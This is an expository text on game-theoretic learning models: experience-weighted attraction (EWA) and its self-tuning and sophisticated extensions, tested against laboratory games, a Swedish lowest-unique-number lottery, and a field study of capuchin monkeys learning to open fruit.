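In equilibrium, both players choose actions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. Player 1 then wins three rounds in eight with any of these actions.

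The learning rules make different predictions after a loss. If Player 1 picks 2 and Player 2 picks 1, Player 1 earns nothing, so a rule that counts only earned payoffs does not predict a shift to another action. But action 1 would have won 5 rupees. With δ = 0.5, this forgone payoff adds 2.5 to action 1's total, and with δ = 1 it adds 5. Whatever Player 2 does, some action is certain to win, so after every loss researchers can check whether people move towards the action that would have won.

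Action 4 provides another test because it never pays Player 1 more than action 2. Anyone who considers forgone payoffs can see this from the table, but someone who learns only from earned payoffs has to try action 4 to discover that it pays badly. Mookherjee and Sopher included a dominated action for this reason. Belief learning can explain choices of action 4 only by assuming mistakes or random changes in what people want.

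Mookherjee and Sopher's own analysis favoured learning from payoffs. With one exception, the best-fitting model for every game and player role assumed that people chose according to the average payoff each action had earned them. Fictitious play and Cournot learning fitted less well, and their estimated coefficients violated the restrictions that a belief learner should satisfy. This is striking because the students had three to five minutes between rounds and a written record of past play, which suited careful thinking about an opponent.

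Camerer and Ho's result is more favourable to belief learning than Mookherjee and Sopher's for the same data, perhaps because they used different tests. Mookherjee and Sopher compared how well models described play, and let the average payoff of one action affect the odds of choosing each of the others separately. With four actions, this general formula allows up to 12 coefficients. Camerer and Ho tested how well models predicted data they had held back, and reinforcement models tended to do relatively worse on this test.

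Belief learning may also predict well here because it predicts little change. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, the average payoff of action 1 after 40 rounds would typically be within about 0.08 wins per round of its true value, 0.375, so a fictitious player's choice probabilities would be nearly constant by then. If people's choices are close to random, a model whose predictions shift sharply after every win will often assign a high probability to the wrong action. A nearly constant forecast is less likely to make such large errors.

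Both studies suggest that early rounds mattered. Mookherjee and Sopher found no sign that people gave more weight to recent rounds, and early results seemed to influence play throughout, which fits a retention rate near 1. But their estimates varied considerably between games and between the early and late rounds of the same game, so it is risky to treat any one set of values as a stable property of the students.

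Doubling the prize did not materially change how far play was from equilibrium. In EWA, doubling every payoff doubles the experience-based differences between attractions, so players choose strategies with higher attractions more often unless payoff sensitivity λ is halved. A λ estimated in rupees at one prize level may therefore give poor predictions at another.

### Coordination games

In a median-action game, each person picks a whole number from 1 to 7. Everyone earns more when the group's median is high, but each person loses money for being far from it. For example, the payoff in dollars could be

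0.60 + 0.10 × median − 0.05 × (distance from median)²

Suppose someone picks 7 and the median is 5. The table shows how much the round adds to the running total for each number, assuming one person's choice does not change the median.

| Number | Payoff, earned or forgone | Added if δ = 0 | Added if δ = 0.5 | Added if δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (chosen) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
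| 5 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.53 | 1.05 |

A reinforcement learner becomes more attached to 7, and so does someone with δ = 0.5. The round adds more to the attraction of 5 than to that of 7 only if δ is above 0.90/1.10, or about 0.82. So if people move quickly to the median, they must be giving forgone payoffs a lot of weight.

Pure belief learning has the opposite difficulty, because it can produce near-unanimity in the end only by making the early adjustment almost immediate. Once the median has settled at 5, choosing 4 or 6 instead costs only 5 cents. If attractions are averages and δ = 1, λ must be about 58 for a person to choose 5 rather than one of its neighbours 90 per cent of the time. With such a high λ, a person with no strong initial beliefs would almost never pick 7 again after the first round.

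EWA can avoid this by setting δ slightly below 1 and adding up payoffs. With δ = 0.85 and φ = 0.8, if someone keeps choosing 5, its attraction eventually exceeds those of 4 and 6 by about 1.04, and a λ of 2.8 is enough for the same 90 per cent. People can then move towards the median because they see what it would have paid, and stay there because the payoffs they receive count for more than those they forgo. Camerer and Ho credit the model's success to letting attractions grow as they do under reinforcement while also substantially raising the attractions of actions people have not chosen.

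### Beauty contests

In a beauty contest, each member of a group names a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to a fixed fraction of the group's average wins a prize. Suppose the fraction is 0.7 and seven people name 20, 30, 35, 40, 50, 60 and 80. The average is 45 and the target is 31.5, so the person who named 30 wins.

The other six earn nothing, so under cumulative reinforcement they have no reason to lower their numbers. If each person had an equal chance of winning every round, about one in five would still have won nothing after ten rounds. Reinforcement would also make the winner more likely to repeat 30, even though that number will be too high once others lower theirs.

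A player who knows the other numbers can work out which guesses would have won. The person who named 60 would have won with 27, 28 or 29, which are slightly below the original target because a lower guess also lowers the average. If δ is above zero, those numbers become more attractive. As the losers move down, the target falls, and still lower numbers have the highest forgone payoffs in the next round.

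In Roth and Erev's simulated market, a buyer's propensity to bid a winning price rose even when another buyer had bid it, so these buyers were already learning from forgone payoffs in the same way.

### Do people share the same parameters?

The early EWA estimates used the same parameters for every player throughout an experiment. Camerer and Ho (1998), in *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Coordination Games*, let the parameters vary across players and over time in the median-action game and in weak-link games, where payoffs depend on the lowest number anyone in the group chooses. They found that the parameters differed between players but changed only slightly over time.

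The same study compared the power and logit choice rules. The power rule makes each action's probability proportional to its attraction raised to the power λ, so attractions of 3 and 1 give the first action a probability of 0.75 when λ = 1 and 0.9 when λ = 2. When λ = 1, the power rule is the same as Roth and Erev's proportional rule. The logit rule fitted at least as well as the power rule, so Camerer and Ho's preference for logit does not seem to have weakened the model in these games.

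In 2008, Teck Hua Ho, Xin Wang and Colin Camerer estimated EWA parameters separately for each player in a centipede game. In this game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let a pot of money grow, and whoever ends it gets the larger share. In their version, both players decided in advance when to stop.

This game leaves some forgone payoffs unknown. A player who ends the game at the third turn learns that the opponent had not planned to stop at the second. But the player does not learn whether the opponent planned to stop at the fourth turn or later, and so cannot tell whether waiting until the fifth would have paid more. If the opponent ends the game first, the player knows that any later plan would have earned the same.

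Ho, Wang and Camerer tried three ways of filling in the unknown payoffs: the last payoff the player had received from that strategy, the average of the payoffs still possible, and the true forgone payoff, as if the player had guessed it correctly. All three improved EWA's predictions. The players fell into two clusters, and neither matched standard reinforcement or belief learning. Although they come from a single type of game, these clusters are better evidence for partial weight on forgone payoffs than a group estimate of 0.5, because pooling people who learn differently can distort the estimates.

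### Switching in signalling games

Anderson and Camerer studied signalling games, in which a receiver sees a sender's message but not the sender's type. These games often have many equilibria, so theorists use "refinements" to discard those that rest on implausible beliefs about unexpected messages. Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt conjectured that the way people form beliefs could still lead them to a less refined equilibrium, and their experiments confirmed this.

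In *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Sender-Receiver Signaling Games*, Anderson and Camerer wrote this account as a special case of EWA and tested it on Brandts and Holt's data. The special case predicted the direction of switching but not its speed, which the full EWA model predicted better.

A model that correctly predicts the direction of learning can still forecast choices poorly if it gets the speed wrong. Suppose 40 per cent of senders now choose a message that almost none chose at first. A model that predicts 80 per cent gets the direction right, but its average log likelihood per choice is −1.05. This is worse than the −0.69 of a model that predicts no learning and gives the two messages equal probability.

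Updating the attraction of the message a sender did not choose improved the predictions only slightly, and in their working paper Anderson and Camerer found that several rules for doing so performed equally well. We therefore cannot tell from the data what people conclude about the message they did not send.

### The wider record

By 2002, Camerer, Ho and Chong had summarised EWA estimates from 31 data sets. In most games δ was between 0.5 and 1, and φ was usually high, as in the 1999 study. The main exception was games with only mixed-strategy equilibria, where δ was low.

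In equilibrium in such a game, every action a player uses earns the same on average, as in the Delhi experiment, so people gain little by responding to forgone payoffs. But in a coordination game or a beauty contest, forgone payoffs can favor moving in the same direction for several rounds. The low values of δ may mean that people give less weight to forgone payoffs when those payoffs are a poor guide to the next round. Estimating δ precisely is also harder when the payoffs contain so little lasting information.

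Eleven of the 31 comparisons tested predictions on new data. EWA did better than reinforcement learning in all 11 and better than belief learning in nine. If EWA and belief learning were equally good and the tests were independent, EWA would do better in at least nine of the 11 about 3 per cent of the time. But the tests are not fully independent, because the same researchers conducted several of them.

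The other 20 comparisons measured fit on the same data used to estimate the parameters, where EWA cannot do worse than its special cases. A statistical test can allow for EWA's extra parameters, but a very small improvement may be enough to pass it. For example, one version of the Delhi experiment produced 800 choices. A model with three extra parameters needs to raise the log likelihood by only about 3.9 to pass a standard test at the 5 per cent level. With 800 choices, that is equivalent to raising the probability it assigns to each actual choice by about half a per cent, such as from 0.400 to 0.402. An improvement that small could be real without making the model noticeably more useful.

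The developers of EWA also did much of the testing that favoured it, though often on other people's experiments. Camerer, Ho and Chong's later paper *Functional EWA* compared models on seven games and then added three more. Either ordinary EWA or a version that replaces its free parameters with functions of experience generally predicted best. One kind of reinforcement learning also predicted well in games with mixed-strategy equilibria, while belief learning fitted worst of the learning models. These results agree with the low values of δ in such games, but are harder to square with the success of belief models in some of the 1999 constant-sum games.

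Independent teams have reported less favourable results, often from games with only mixed equilibria. EWA was one of the weaker learning models at predicting play in Erev and colleagues' randomly generated games. In Nyarko and Schotter's Green and Red game, it fitted individual choices only slightly better than weighted fictitious play, and much less well than the players' stated beliefs. EWA's main advantage helps little in these games, because the action that would have paid more in one round is often no better in the next. The games are therefore a poor test of its success in coordination games and beauty contests, but the results count against using it as a general forecasting model.

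## Self-adjusting parameters and players who anticipate learning

Critics objected that EWA has too many parameters and that a forecaster facing a new game does not know which values to use. A second objection was that the model's players consider only past play. They ignore the fact that other people are learning too, and they behave the same way whether or not they will meet the same opponent again. EWA's developers addressed each objection with an extension.

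### Letting experience set the parameters

Self-tuning EWA, known in earlier papers as EWA Lite or functional EWA, is Ho and colleagues' version of EWA with fewer free parameters. It keeps EWA's equations for updating attractions and the logit rule, but recalculates φ and δ for each player after every round.

The retention rate φ falls when the opponent does something unexpected. Let h_k be the share of all rounds so far, including the latest, in which the opponent chose action k. Let r_k be 1 for the action the opponent has just chosen and 0 for every other action. Then

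surprise index = sum of (h_k − r_k)² over all the opponent's actions

φ = 1 − (surprise index)/2

Suppose the opponent picks A four times and then B. The shares are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, while the latest round counts as 0 for A and 1 for B. The index is therefore 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28, and φ is 0.36. Other histories give different values:

| Opponent's first five choices | Surprise index after round 5 | Retention rate φ |
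|---|---|---|
| A A A A A | 0 | 1.00 |
| A B A A B | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| A C D E B | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| A A A A B | 1.28 | 0.36 |

B is new in both of the last two rows, but more surprising after four identical choices than after four different ones. A longer run makes the switch more surprising, and a B after nine As lowers φ to 0.19. If the opponent in the last row keeps choosing B, φ rises to 0.56 in the next round and 0.67 in the one after. The formula gives high values in the first few rounds, when people often learn quickly, so Camerer and colleagues start φ at 0.5 and phase the formula in gradually.

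In a game whose only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, players should expect their opponents to vary their choices. The model therefore compares the long-run share of each choice with its share in the last W rounds, where W is the number of actions a player uses in equilibrium. With W = 2, an opponent who alternates between A and B causes almost no surprise, but one who picks between them at random still does. Once the long-run shares are close to one half, any two identical choices in a row lower φ to 0.75, and a random opponent repeats a choice about half the time. Five such repeats in ten rounds would cut the weight of an old payoff to 24 per cent, even though the opponent's behaviour had not changed.

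The first version of the model set the forgone-payoff weight at δ = φ/W. Dividing by W keeps δ low in games with mixed equilibria, where earlier estimates had been low. Because δ depends on φ, players stick more closely to their own past choices when an opponent's behaviour is changing fast, which Camerer and colleagues compare to an animal freezing in response to danger. In later work they set δ to 1 for any action that would have done at least as well as the one chosen, and to 0 for any other. They also fixed N(0) at 1 and κ at 0, having found that a function for κ added little, which left only payoff sensitivity, λ, to estimate.

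In a game with an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, the two rules for δ turn experienced players into opposite kinds of learner. As the opponent's play settles down, the first rule moves δ towards 1, and with κ at 0 the player becomes a fictitious player. Under the second rule, a player who has found the best reply ignores all the worse ones, and so becomes a reinforcement learner. Camerer and colleagues report that the second rule fits slightly worse but defend it as easier to interpret. If two such different rules fit almost equally well, choices made after play has settled probably reveal little about how people treat forgone payoffs.

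### Seven games

Camerer and colleagues tested the first version on seven kinds of game: the Delhi constant-sum games, the median-action game, beauty contests, a patent race, a price-matching game, a game of entry into two markets, and the "continental divide", a coordination game described below. They estimated each model on 70 per cent of the participants and forecast the 4,674 choices made by the rest. The first column below gives the sum of the log likelihoods from separate estimates for each game. The second comes from estimates in which the games share every parameter except λ.

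| Model | Separate parameters for each game | Shared parameters, except λ |
|---|---|---|
| Self-tuning EWA | −6,853 | −6,852 |
| EWA | −6,730 | −7,100 |
| Weighted fictitious play | −7,331 | −7,935 |
| Reinforcement learning, adjusted for payoff variability | −7,412 | −9,128 |

Self-tuning EWA has the same score in both columns, apart from rounding, because λ is its only parameter. It scores 123 points below EWA when EWA's parameters can differ between games, and 248 points above EWA when they must be the same in every game. The functions therefore recover about two thirds of what EWA gains from separate parameters. Self-tuning EWA typically assigned a probability of 0.23 to the action a person chose, compared with 0.22 for EWA with shared values, so the practical difference is small. Quantal response equilibrium, the noisy version of Nash equilibrium, scored about −9,100, which corresponds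 to a typical probability of 0.14.

Belief learning mispredicted the spread of choices in the continental divide game, in which groups of seven people chose numbers from 1 to 14 and each person's payoff depended on their own number and the group's median. In one equilibrium everyone chose 3 and earned 60 cents, and in the other everyone chose 12 and earned $1.12. All five groups that started with a median below 7 moved towards 3, and all five that started above 7 moved towards 12. Choices ended up more tightly clustered around 12 than around 3. Missing the median by one cost 2 cents at either equilibrium, so belief learning, which responds only to differences in expected payoffs, predicts the same spread around both. With δ = 0.69, the value self-tuning EWA produced, a player at 3 credits that number with 60 cents and its neighbours with 0.69 × 58, or 40 cents. At 12 the figures are 112 and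 76. The gap is 20 cents at 3 and 36 cents at 12, so self-tuning EWA predicts tighter clustering around 12.

Calling this a one-parameter model understates what goes into it. The modeller has to know the game's equilibrium to set W, although Camerer and colleagues suggest instead counting the actions that people have recently chosen often. The functions were found through a search guided partly by earlier estimates from similar games. λ also still varied between games after payoffs were converted into a common currency. Without a value for λ in a new game, the model can therefore predict which action is most likely, but not how likely it is.

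It also needs starting attractions, which most of the tests took from first-round choices. Camerer and colleagues tried setting them from the predictions of their cognitive hierarchy model instead. In that model, some players choose at random, and the rest assume that others think fewer steps ahead than they do and respond accordingly. This adds a parameter, the average number of thinking steps, but requires no first-round data. The combination scored −6,986, still better than EWA with shared parameters.

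Some readers suspected that the search for good functions had overfitted the seven games. In response, the researchers announced at conferences in 2001 that they would analyse any data sent to them by the end of the year. They received three data sets and first analysed one from a beauty contest run by Kocher and Sutter. EWA and belief learning both scored −279 on its 80 held-back choices, compared with −309 for self-tuning EWA and −346 for quantal response equilibrium. This gives some support to self-tuning EWA's advantage over equilibrium, but the game was very like one of the original seven. The ten-game comparison by Camerer and colleagues in *Functional EWA* gave broadly similar results.

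### What a forecast is worth

Because a log likelihood doesn't measure how useful a model would be to a player, Camerer and Ho proposed measuring its economic value. This is how much more people would have earned by acting on the model's forecasts. In each round, the researchers use the model to forecast what the other players will do next, and calculate which action would earn the most on average if the forecast were right. They then subtract what the person actually earned from what that action would have earned given the others' actual choices. At equilibrium, no model can have positive economic value, because people already predict each other correctly.

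In the table below, each model's parameters come from the other six games. The figures are percentage changes in earnings.

| | Quantal response equilibrium | Reinforcement learning | Belief learning | EWA | Self-tuning EWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty contest | −63.5 | −7.2 | 26.7 | 40.8 | 49.9 |
| Price matching | 2.7 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 10.3 |
| Constant-sum games | −1.8 | 5.8 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
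| Continental divide | −30.4 | −9.4 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Patent race | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Median action | −1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Market entry | 9.9 | −1.9 | −1.3 | −1.1 | −2.7 |

Equilibrium advice is very bad in a beauty contest because it recommends very low numbers long before other people have reached them. Following reinforcement learning's advice also loses money there, because the model underestimates how fast other people move towards those numbers. A forecast can be good even if following it raises earnings by only a small percentage. In the continental divide game, people earned an average of $8.37 and could have earned $8.92 with perfect foresight, so a 5 per cent increase in earnings is about 80 per cent of the possible gain.

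The first version of the comparison, *Economic Value of EWA Lite* (2001), reported that one of the two EWA models added the most economic value in every game but one. The later figures above show two exceptions, the patent race and market entry.

These calculations assume that the other players would have made the same choices even if one person had followed the advice. Camerer and colleagues expected any change in the others' choices, the "boomerang effect", to be small, because most of the games used random pairing or groups large enough to dilute one person's influence. Ho, Camerer and Chong, in *The Economics of Learning Models*, later controlled for this effect and still found that self-tuning EWA added the most value. The measure can still only show what the advice is worth to one person, because if everyone followed it, the forecasts behind it would no longer match how people play.

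### Players who expect others to learn

A learning model does not describe a player who profits from its forecasts. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2000), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, added such players to the model. A fraction α of players are sophisticated, and the rest are adaptive and learn by EWA. Sophisticated players forecast what the adaptive players will do and respond to it. They may misjudge how many others are like them, so the model has a separate parameter, α′, for the fraction they believe to be sophisticated.

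For a sophisticated player, the attraction of action j is its expected payoff against this imagined mixture:

A_j = sum over k of [α′ × P_k(sophisticated) + (1 − α′) × P_k(adaptive)] × π(j, k)

Here P_k is the probability that an opponent of a given kind will choose k in the next round, and π(j, k) is the payoff from j if that happens. The logit rule turns these attractions into the choice probabilities of sophisticated players. Those probabilities also appear on the right-hand side of the equation, so the modeller has to find attractions and probabilities that are consistent with each other.

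A beauty contest with a target of 0.7 times the average shows what this does. Suppose the adaptive players will name 30 on average, and ignore both noise and the effect of one person's number on the average. If sophisticated players all name x, each expects an average of α′x + (1 − α′) × 30 and aims at 0.7 of it:

x = 0.7 × [α′x + (1 − α′) × 30]

With α′ = 0, the solution is 21. With α′ = 0.41 it is about 17, with α′ = 0.9 about 6, and with α′ = 1 it is zero, the Nash equilibrium. At α′ = 1 the equation no longer includes the adaptive players, so x is zero however high the numbers they choose. A sophisticated player who wrongly believes that everyone else is sophisticated will therefore choose too low a number. If α is also 1, the belief is correct and everyone plays the equilibrium. With α = α′ = 1 and a finite λ, the result is quantal response equilibrium. Both equilibrium theories are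 thus special cases in which all players anticipate what the others will do and correctly believe that the others do the same.

Camerer and colleagues estimated the model using data from beauty contests played by students in Singapore. Some students were new to the game, and others had already played ten rounds with a different target.

| | Inexperienced | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated players (α) | 24% | 77% |
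| Sophisticated players' belief about that share (α′) | 0% | 41% |
| Log likelihood on new data, with sophistication | −968 | −710 |
| Log likelihood on new data, adaptive players only | −992 | −925 |

Both groups of sophisticated players underestimated how many others were like them. The students improved with experience, and they could not simply have carried over a habit of naming low numbers, because the target in the experienced students' earlier game was more than the group's average. Camerer and colleagues conclude that the experienced students had learned that other people learn.

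Adding sophistication to the model also changed the other estimates. For inexperienced players, the best value of φ rose from zero, which would mean that they responded only to the last round, to 0.44. Anticipation had apparently shown up as forgetting in the adaptive model, because an adaptive player keeps up best with a falling target by responding only to the last round. An estimated retention rate may therefore reflect what the model leaves out as well as how people remember.

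### Teaching an opponent who learns

So far, the sophisticated players care only about the next round. If they will face the same learners again, they may gain by giving up money now to change what the learners do later. Camerer and colleagues call this strategic teaching. To include it, they add the payoff a player expects in the next round to the best total payoff the player can expect from all the remaining rounds. An adaptive player gives those later payoffs no weight, so only a teacher's behaviour depends on whether the opponent will come back or can see what happened before.

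They applied the model to a trust game that Camerer and Weigelt had published in 1988. One borrower meets a lender in each of eight rounds, and every lender sees what happened in the earlier ones. Normal borrowers earn most in a single round by defaulting. The experimenters paid a few "honest" borrowers differently, so that they earned more by repaying, and lenders did not know which kind they faced.

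| | Lender earns | Normal borrower earns | Honest borrower earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan, borrower repays | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Loan, borrower defaults | −100 | 150 | 0 |
| No loan | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A normal borrower who defaults in round 1 and never gets another loan earns 150 + 7 × 10 = 220. One who repays seven loans and defaults on the eighth earns 570. Teaching becomes less attractive towards the end and has no value in round 8, when no later lenders remain. Repaying in round 7 costs 90, and a loan in round 8 is worth 140 more than no loan, so repaying is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of that last loan by more than 90/140, or about 64 percentage points.

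Normal borrowers also repay at first in the standard equilibrium, but it requires more calculation from both sides. After every loan, lenders revise the probability that the borrower is honest, and normal borrowers default late in the game with exactly the probabilities that keep lenders uncertain. In the teaching model, lenders only learn whether lending is profitable. People in the experiment played roughly as both theories predict. With experience, lenders made loans in the early rounds but rarely in the last two, and normal borrowers who got a loan in those last two rounds usually defaulted.

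Camerer and colleagues compared their teaching model with a version of quantal response equilibrium that allows for foresight and changing beliefs about the borrower. On 2,894 held-out choices, the teaching model predicted the action correctly 75.8 per cent of the time and the equilibrium model 72.3 per cent. Their log likelihoods were −1,468 and −1,544, equivalent to geometric mean probabilities of 0.60 and 0.59 for the actual choices. The teaching model did better in six of the eight sessions.

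The models differ more clearly in their parameter estimates than in these scores. In the teaching model, an estimated 89 per cent of borrowers were teachers. The equilibrium model fitted best when lenders believed that 91 per cent of borrowers with normal payoffs would act as if they were honest, whereas earlier studies put that figure at 10 to 20 per cent. Each model thus explains the early repayments by giving almost every borrower a reason to repay. Defaults rose sharply in rounds 7 and 8, which the teaching model predicts and the equilibrium model does not. Even the teaching model predicts too few defaults in the last round and too few refusals to lend overall.

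Teaching also makes the model much more complicated. The model assumes that lenders learn from other lenders' loans as if they had made those loans themselves. Lenders also learn from the same round of earlier eight-round games, and the strength of that influence is another parameter, estimated at 0.93. To save computing time, the researchers considered only plans in which a borrower who has started to default never goes back to repaying. An earlier version estimated separate learning parameters for lenders and borrowers. Self-tuning EWA made that unnecessary, but none of these additional assumptions follows from self-tuning EWA. A researcher applying the model to a different repeated game would have to decide again what the learners can observe and which plans a teacher considers.

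## Evidence from outside the laboratory

In the trust game, the experimenters knew what every lender had seen and what each outcome paid. Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have to guess at some of this. They can still test a learning model with field experiments, in which they change something in a natural setting and record what happens, or with records of everyday behavior, such as betting or buying groceries. They cannot test it with a simulated market or road network, because they program the simulated agents to follow the learning rule.

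Some later papers treat Arthur's laboratory data as field evidence. Similarly, Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, credit Erev and Roth's model with explaining "field experiments", although Erev and Roth used laboratory games.

### A lottery for the lowest unique number

On 29 January 2007 the Swedish state gambling company Svenska Spel launched a daily lottery called Limbo. Each bet cost 10 kronor (about one euro) and consisted of a whole number from 1 to 99,999. A person could place up to six bets a day. Whoever chose the lowest number that nobody else had chosen won at least 100,000 kronor. For example, if seven people chose 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 8, the person with 2 would win.

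A low number beats every higher one if only one player chooses it, but other players are more likely to choose it. With three players and three numbers, the symmetric equilibrium is to choose 1 with probability 0.46 and 2 and 3 with probability 0.27 each. A player then has a 29 per cent chance of winning with any of the three numbers. For a game the size of the lottery, the equilibrium is so hard to compute that players are very unlikely to have worked it out.

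Östling, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Testing Game Theory in the Field*, compared play with this equilibrium and found surprisingly strong convergence. Their data cover the first 49 days, with an average of 53,783 bets a day. Mohlin, Östling and Wang (2018), in *Learning by Similarity-weighted Imitation in Winner-takes-all Games*, used the same data to study how players converged.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 7 | Equilibrium |
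|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number chosen | 4,512 | 2,963 | 2,294 | 2,484 | 2,595 |
| Median number chosen | 1,203 | 1,552 | 1,604 | 1,936 | 2,542 |
| Average winning number | 1,159 | 1,906 | 1,818 | 1,982 | 2,595 |
| Overlap with equilibrium | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

The overlap is the share of choices that matches the equilibrium distribution. Because of chance, it would be only about 0.87 even if everyone played the equilibrium. At first, people chose very low and very high numbers too often. They gradually chose the numbers in between more often, though a statistical test still rejects equilibrium in the last week.

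Östling and colleagues explain some of the departures from equilibrium with the cognitive hierarchy model. In the weekly estimates in their online appendix, the average number of thinking steps rises from 1.8 in the first week to 6.1 in the seventh. With these estimates, the model describes each week's play well, but it does not explain why people would think three times as many steps ahead after six weeks.

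### Copying the winner's neighbourhood

Reinforcement learning is far too slow to explain the change. Over the 49 days, about 2.6 million bets produced 49 first prizes, so someone who placed one bet every day had about a one in 1,100 chance of winning one. Until they won, a rule that counts only earned payoffs would leave their choices unchanged.

The lottery's smaller prizes weaken this argument a little. Numbers close to the winning one could earn 1,000 or 20 kronor, and the 20-kronor prizes accounted for 17.5 per cent of the money staked. That implies about 4,700 20-kronor prizes a day, or one for every 11 bets. These prizes would have reinforced numbers near the winner, but each was worth only twice the cost of a bet.

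Forgone payoffs do not help much either. A player who knows only the winning number cannot tell whether a lower number would have won, because either nobody chose it or at least two people did. Mohlin and colleagues therefore argue that EWA does not apply. Even full information would rarely have revealed a missed first prize, because on 43 of the 49 days people had already taken every number below the winner, so a losing bettor could not have won first prize by switching a single bet.

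In Mohlin and colleagues' model, everyone learns from the winning number, whoever chose it. Each number has an attraction, and a win raises the attractions of the winning number and its neighbours by amounts that shrink with distance. If 10 wins and the window is 3, the model adds 0.33 to the attraction of 10, 0.22 to those of 9 and 11, and 0.11 to those of 8 and 12. The attractions are running totals, and the proportional rule turns them into choice probabilities.

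This kind of imitation can lead towards equilibrium because numbers that too few people choose win disproportionately often, and imitators move towards them until the advantage disappears. In a version without neighbours, Mohlin and colleagues show that the average path follows the replicator equation multiplied by the expected number of players. Learning is faster by that factor than when people learn only from their own wins, because everyone learns from every win.

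The best-fitting window for the lottery was 1,999, so a win could also raise the attractions of 3,996 other numbers. The table gives the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual shares, and lower values mean a better fit.

| Model | Starting point | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Actual choices on the first day | 0.0044 |
| Fictitious play | Actual choices on the first day | 0.0075 |
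| Imitation | All numbers equally likely | 0.0083 |
| Equilibrium | None needed | 0.0107 |

Imitation fits best, but much of its advantage over equilibrium comes from starting with people's actual choices. Changes in each number's popularity after a win provide more direct evidence. Mohlin and colleagues used these changes to estimate how much each win reinforced every number, without assuming that numbers near the winning one gained anything. The gains were largest close to the winning number and shrank on both sides, roughly as expected with a window of 1,000.

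### What the lottery records conceal

Players could ask a computer to pick a random number, and the records do not show which bets were made this way. According to Östling and colleagues, the computer drew numbers from 1 to 15,000 in the first week. After that, the top of its range was the average 90th percentile of the previous seven days' choices. Some of the fall in the average number may therefore have come from changes in the computer's range rather than from learning. If one bet in five was random, lowering the top of the range from 15,000 to 10,000 would by itself reduce the overall average by 500.

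We also do not know what players saw. The winning number appeared on television every day, and the company's website offered the full list of past choices as raw text and a histogram of the previous day's bets. Because the data are daily totals, we cannot distinguish people who changed their choices from newcomers who chose differently.

*Game stopped after cheat allegations*, in The Local, reported that Svenska Spel closed the lottery after a newspaper revealed that players were working together in organised groups to guarantee winnings of up to 90,000 kronor at a time. A group that spread its bets over neglected numbers would have moved play towards equilibrium without imitating anyone.

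A laboratory version removed most of these uncertainties. About 27 people at a time chose numbers from 1 to 99, the only prize was $7, and players learned only the winning number and their own payoff. Play again approached equilibrium quickly. In the first five rounds, imitation had an error of 0.81, compared with 1.44 for reinforcement learning with the same kind of window. But over all 49 rounds, imitation fit only slightly better than equilibrium (8.76 against 8.79), because people had done most of their learning early.

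Mohlin and colleagues had designed the model after seeing the lottery data, so they tested it on three new games in Taipei. In two of them, the window from the laboratory lottery worked almost as well as the best possible window. The second-lowest unique number won in one of these games. In the other, the unique number nearest the middle won, and the model worked only when similarity meant distance from the middle. In the third game, a beauty contest, the window fitted badly over 20 rounds because most players soon settled on exactly the same number. These results make imitation more convincing as an account of early learning in games with one visible winner.

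### Capuchins learning to open a fruit

Barrett, McElreath and Perry (2017) ran a field experiment with 25 wild white-faced capuchin monkeys in Costa Rica, reported in *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions*. They gave the monkeys panamá fruits, which have a hard husk and stinging hairs around nutritious seeds. The fruit was rare in the group's territory, but five adults had come from groups that ate it often. Over 75 days, the researchers recorded how each monkey tried to open a fruit, how long it took, and which other monkeys were watching.

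In the model, a failure has a payoff of zero and a success has a payoff of 1/ln(seconds taken). The last column below is a rough estimate of each technique's average payoff: its success rate times the payoff for its median time.

| Technique | Success rate | Median seconds to open | Approximate average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canine seam (splitting the seam with the canine teeth) | 89% | 42 | 0.24 |
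| Chewing a hole | 66% | 212 | 0.12 |
| Biting opposite corners | 38% | 29 | 0.11 |
| Peeling the back | 51% | 119 | 0.11 |

An immigrant male introduced the canine-seam technique, which became the most common one in the group. Two adults who already knew how to open the fruit switched to it. The youngest monkeys did not use it, probably because their mouths were too small and weak.

Barrett and colleagues extended EWA by letting social information influence choices directly:

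P = (1 − γ) × I + γ × S

Here I is the probability of choosing a technique from the monkey's own experience, S is the probability of choosing it from what the monkey has seen others do in the past 14 days, and γ is the weight on social information. The logit rule turns attractions into I. The attractions follow a rule like averaged reinforcement, with no term for forgone payoffs. (Barrett and colleagues use φ for the weight on the new payoff, which is 1 minus the retention rate.)

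The social probability S of a technique is proportional to

N^f × exp(β × observed payoff + other cues)

where N is how often the monkey has seen the technique. If f is 1, monkeys copy techniques in proportion to how often they see them. If f is above 1, they conform to the majority, and if it is below 1, they favour rare techniques. A positive β means that they prefer techniques that have paid well for others. The other cues are the demonstrator's age, rank, kinship and similarity in age to the observer.

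The median estimates were 0.14 for γ, 0.38 for f and 1.02 for β, and the retention rate was about 0.85. Younger monkeys gave more weight both to social information and to their own latest results. In a comparison of nine models, the one with all the cues received 94 per cent of the weight, and there was very strong evidence of some social learning.

A small γ can still have a large effect. Suppose a monkey's usual technique has an attraction of 0.2 and a new one has an attraction of zero. With the estimated payoff sensitivity of 21, the monkey would try the new technique only 1.5 per cent of the time without social information. If S is 0.36, social information raises this to about 6 per cent. Once the monkey has tried the technique, it can learn from its own results.

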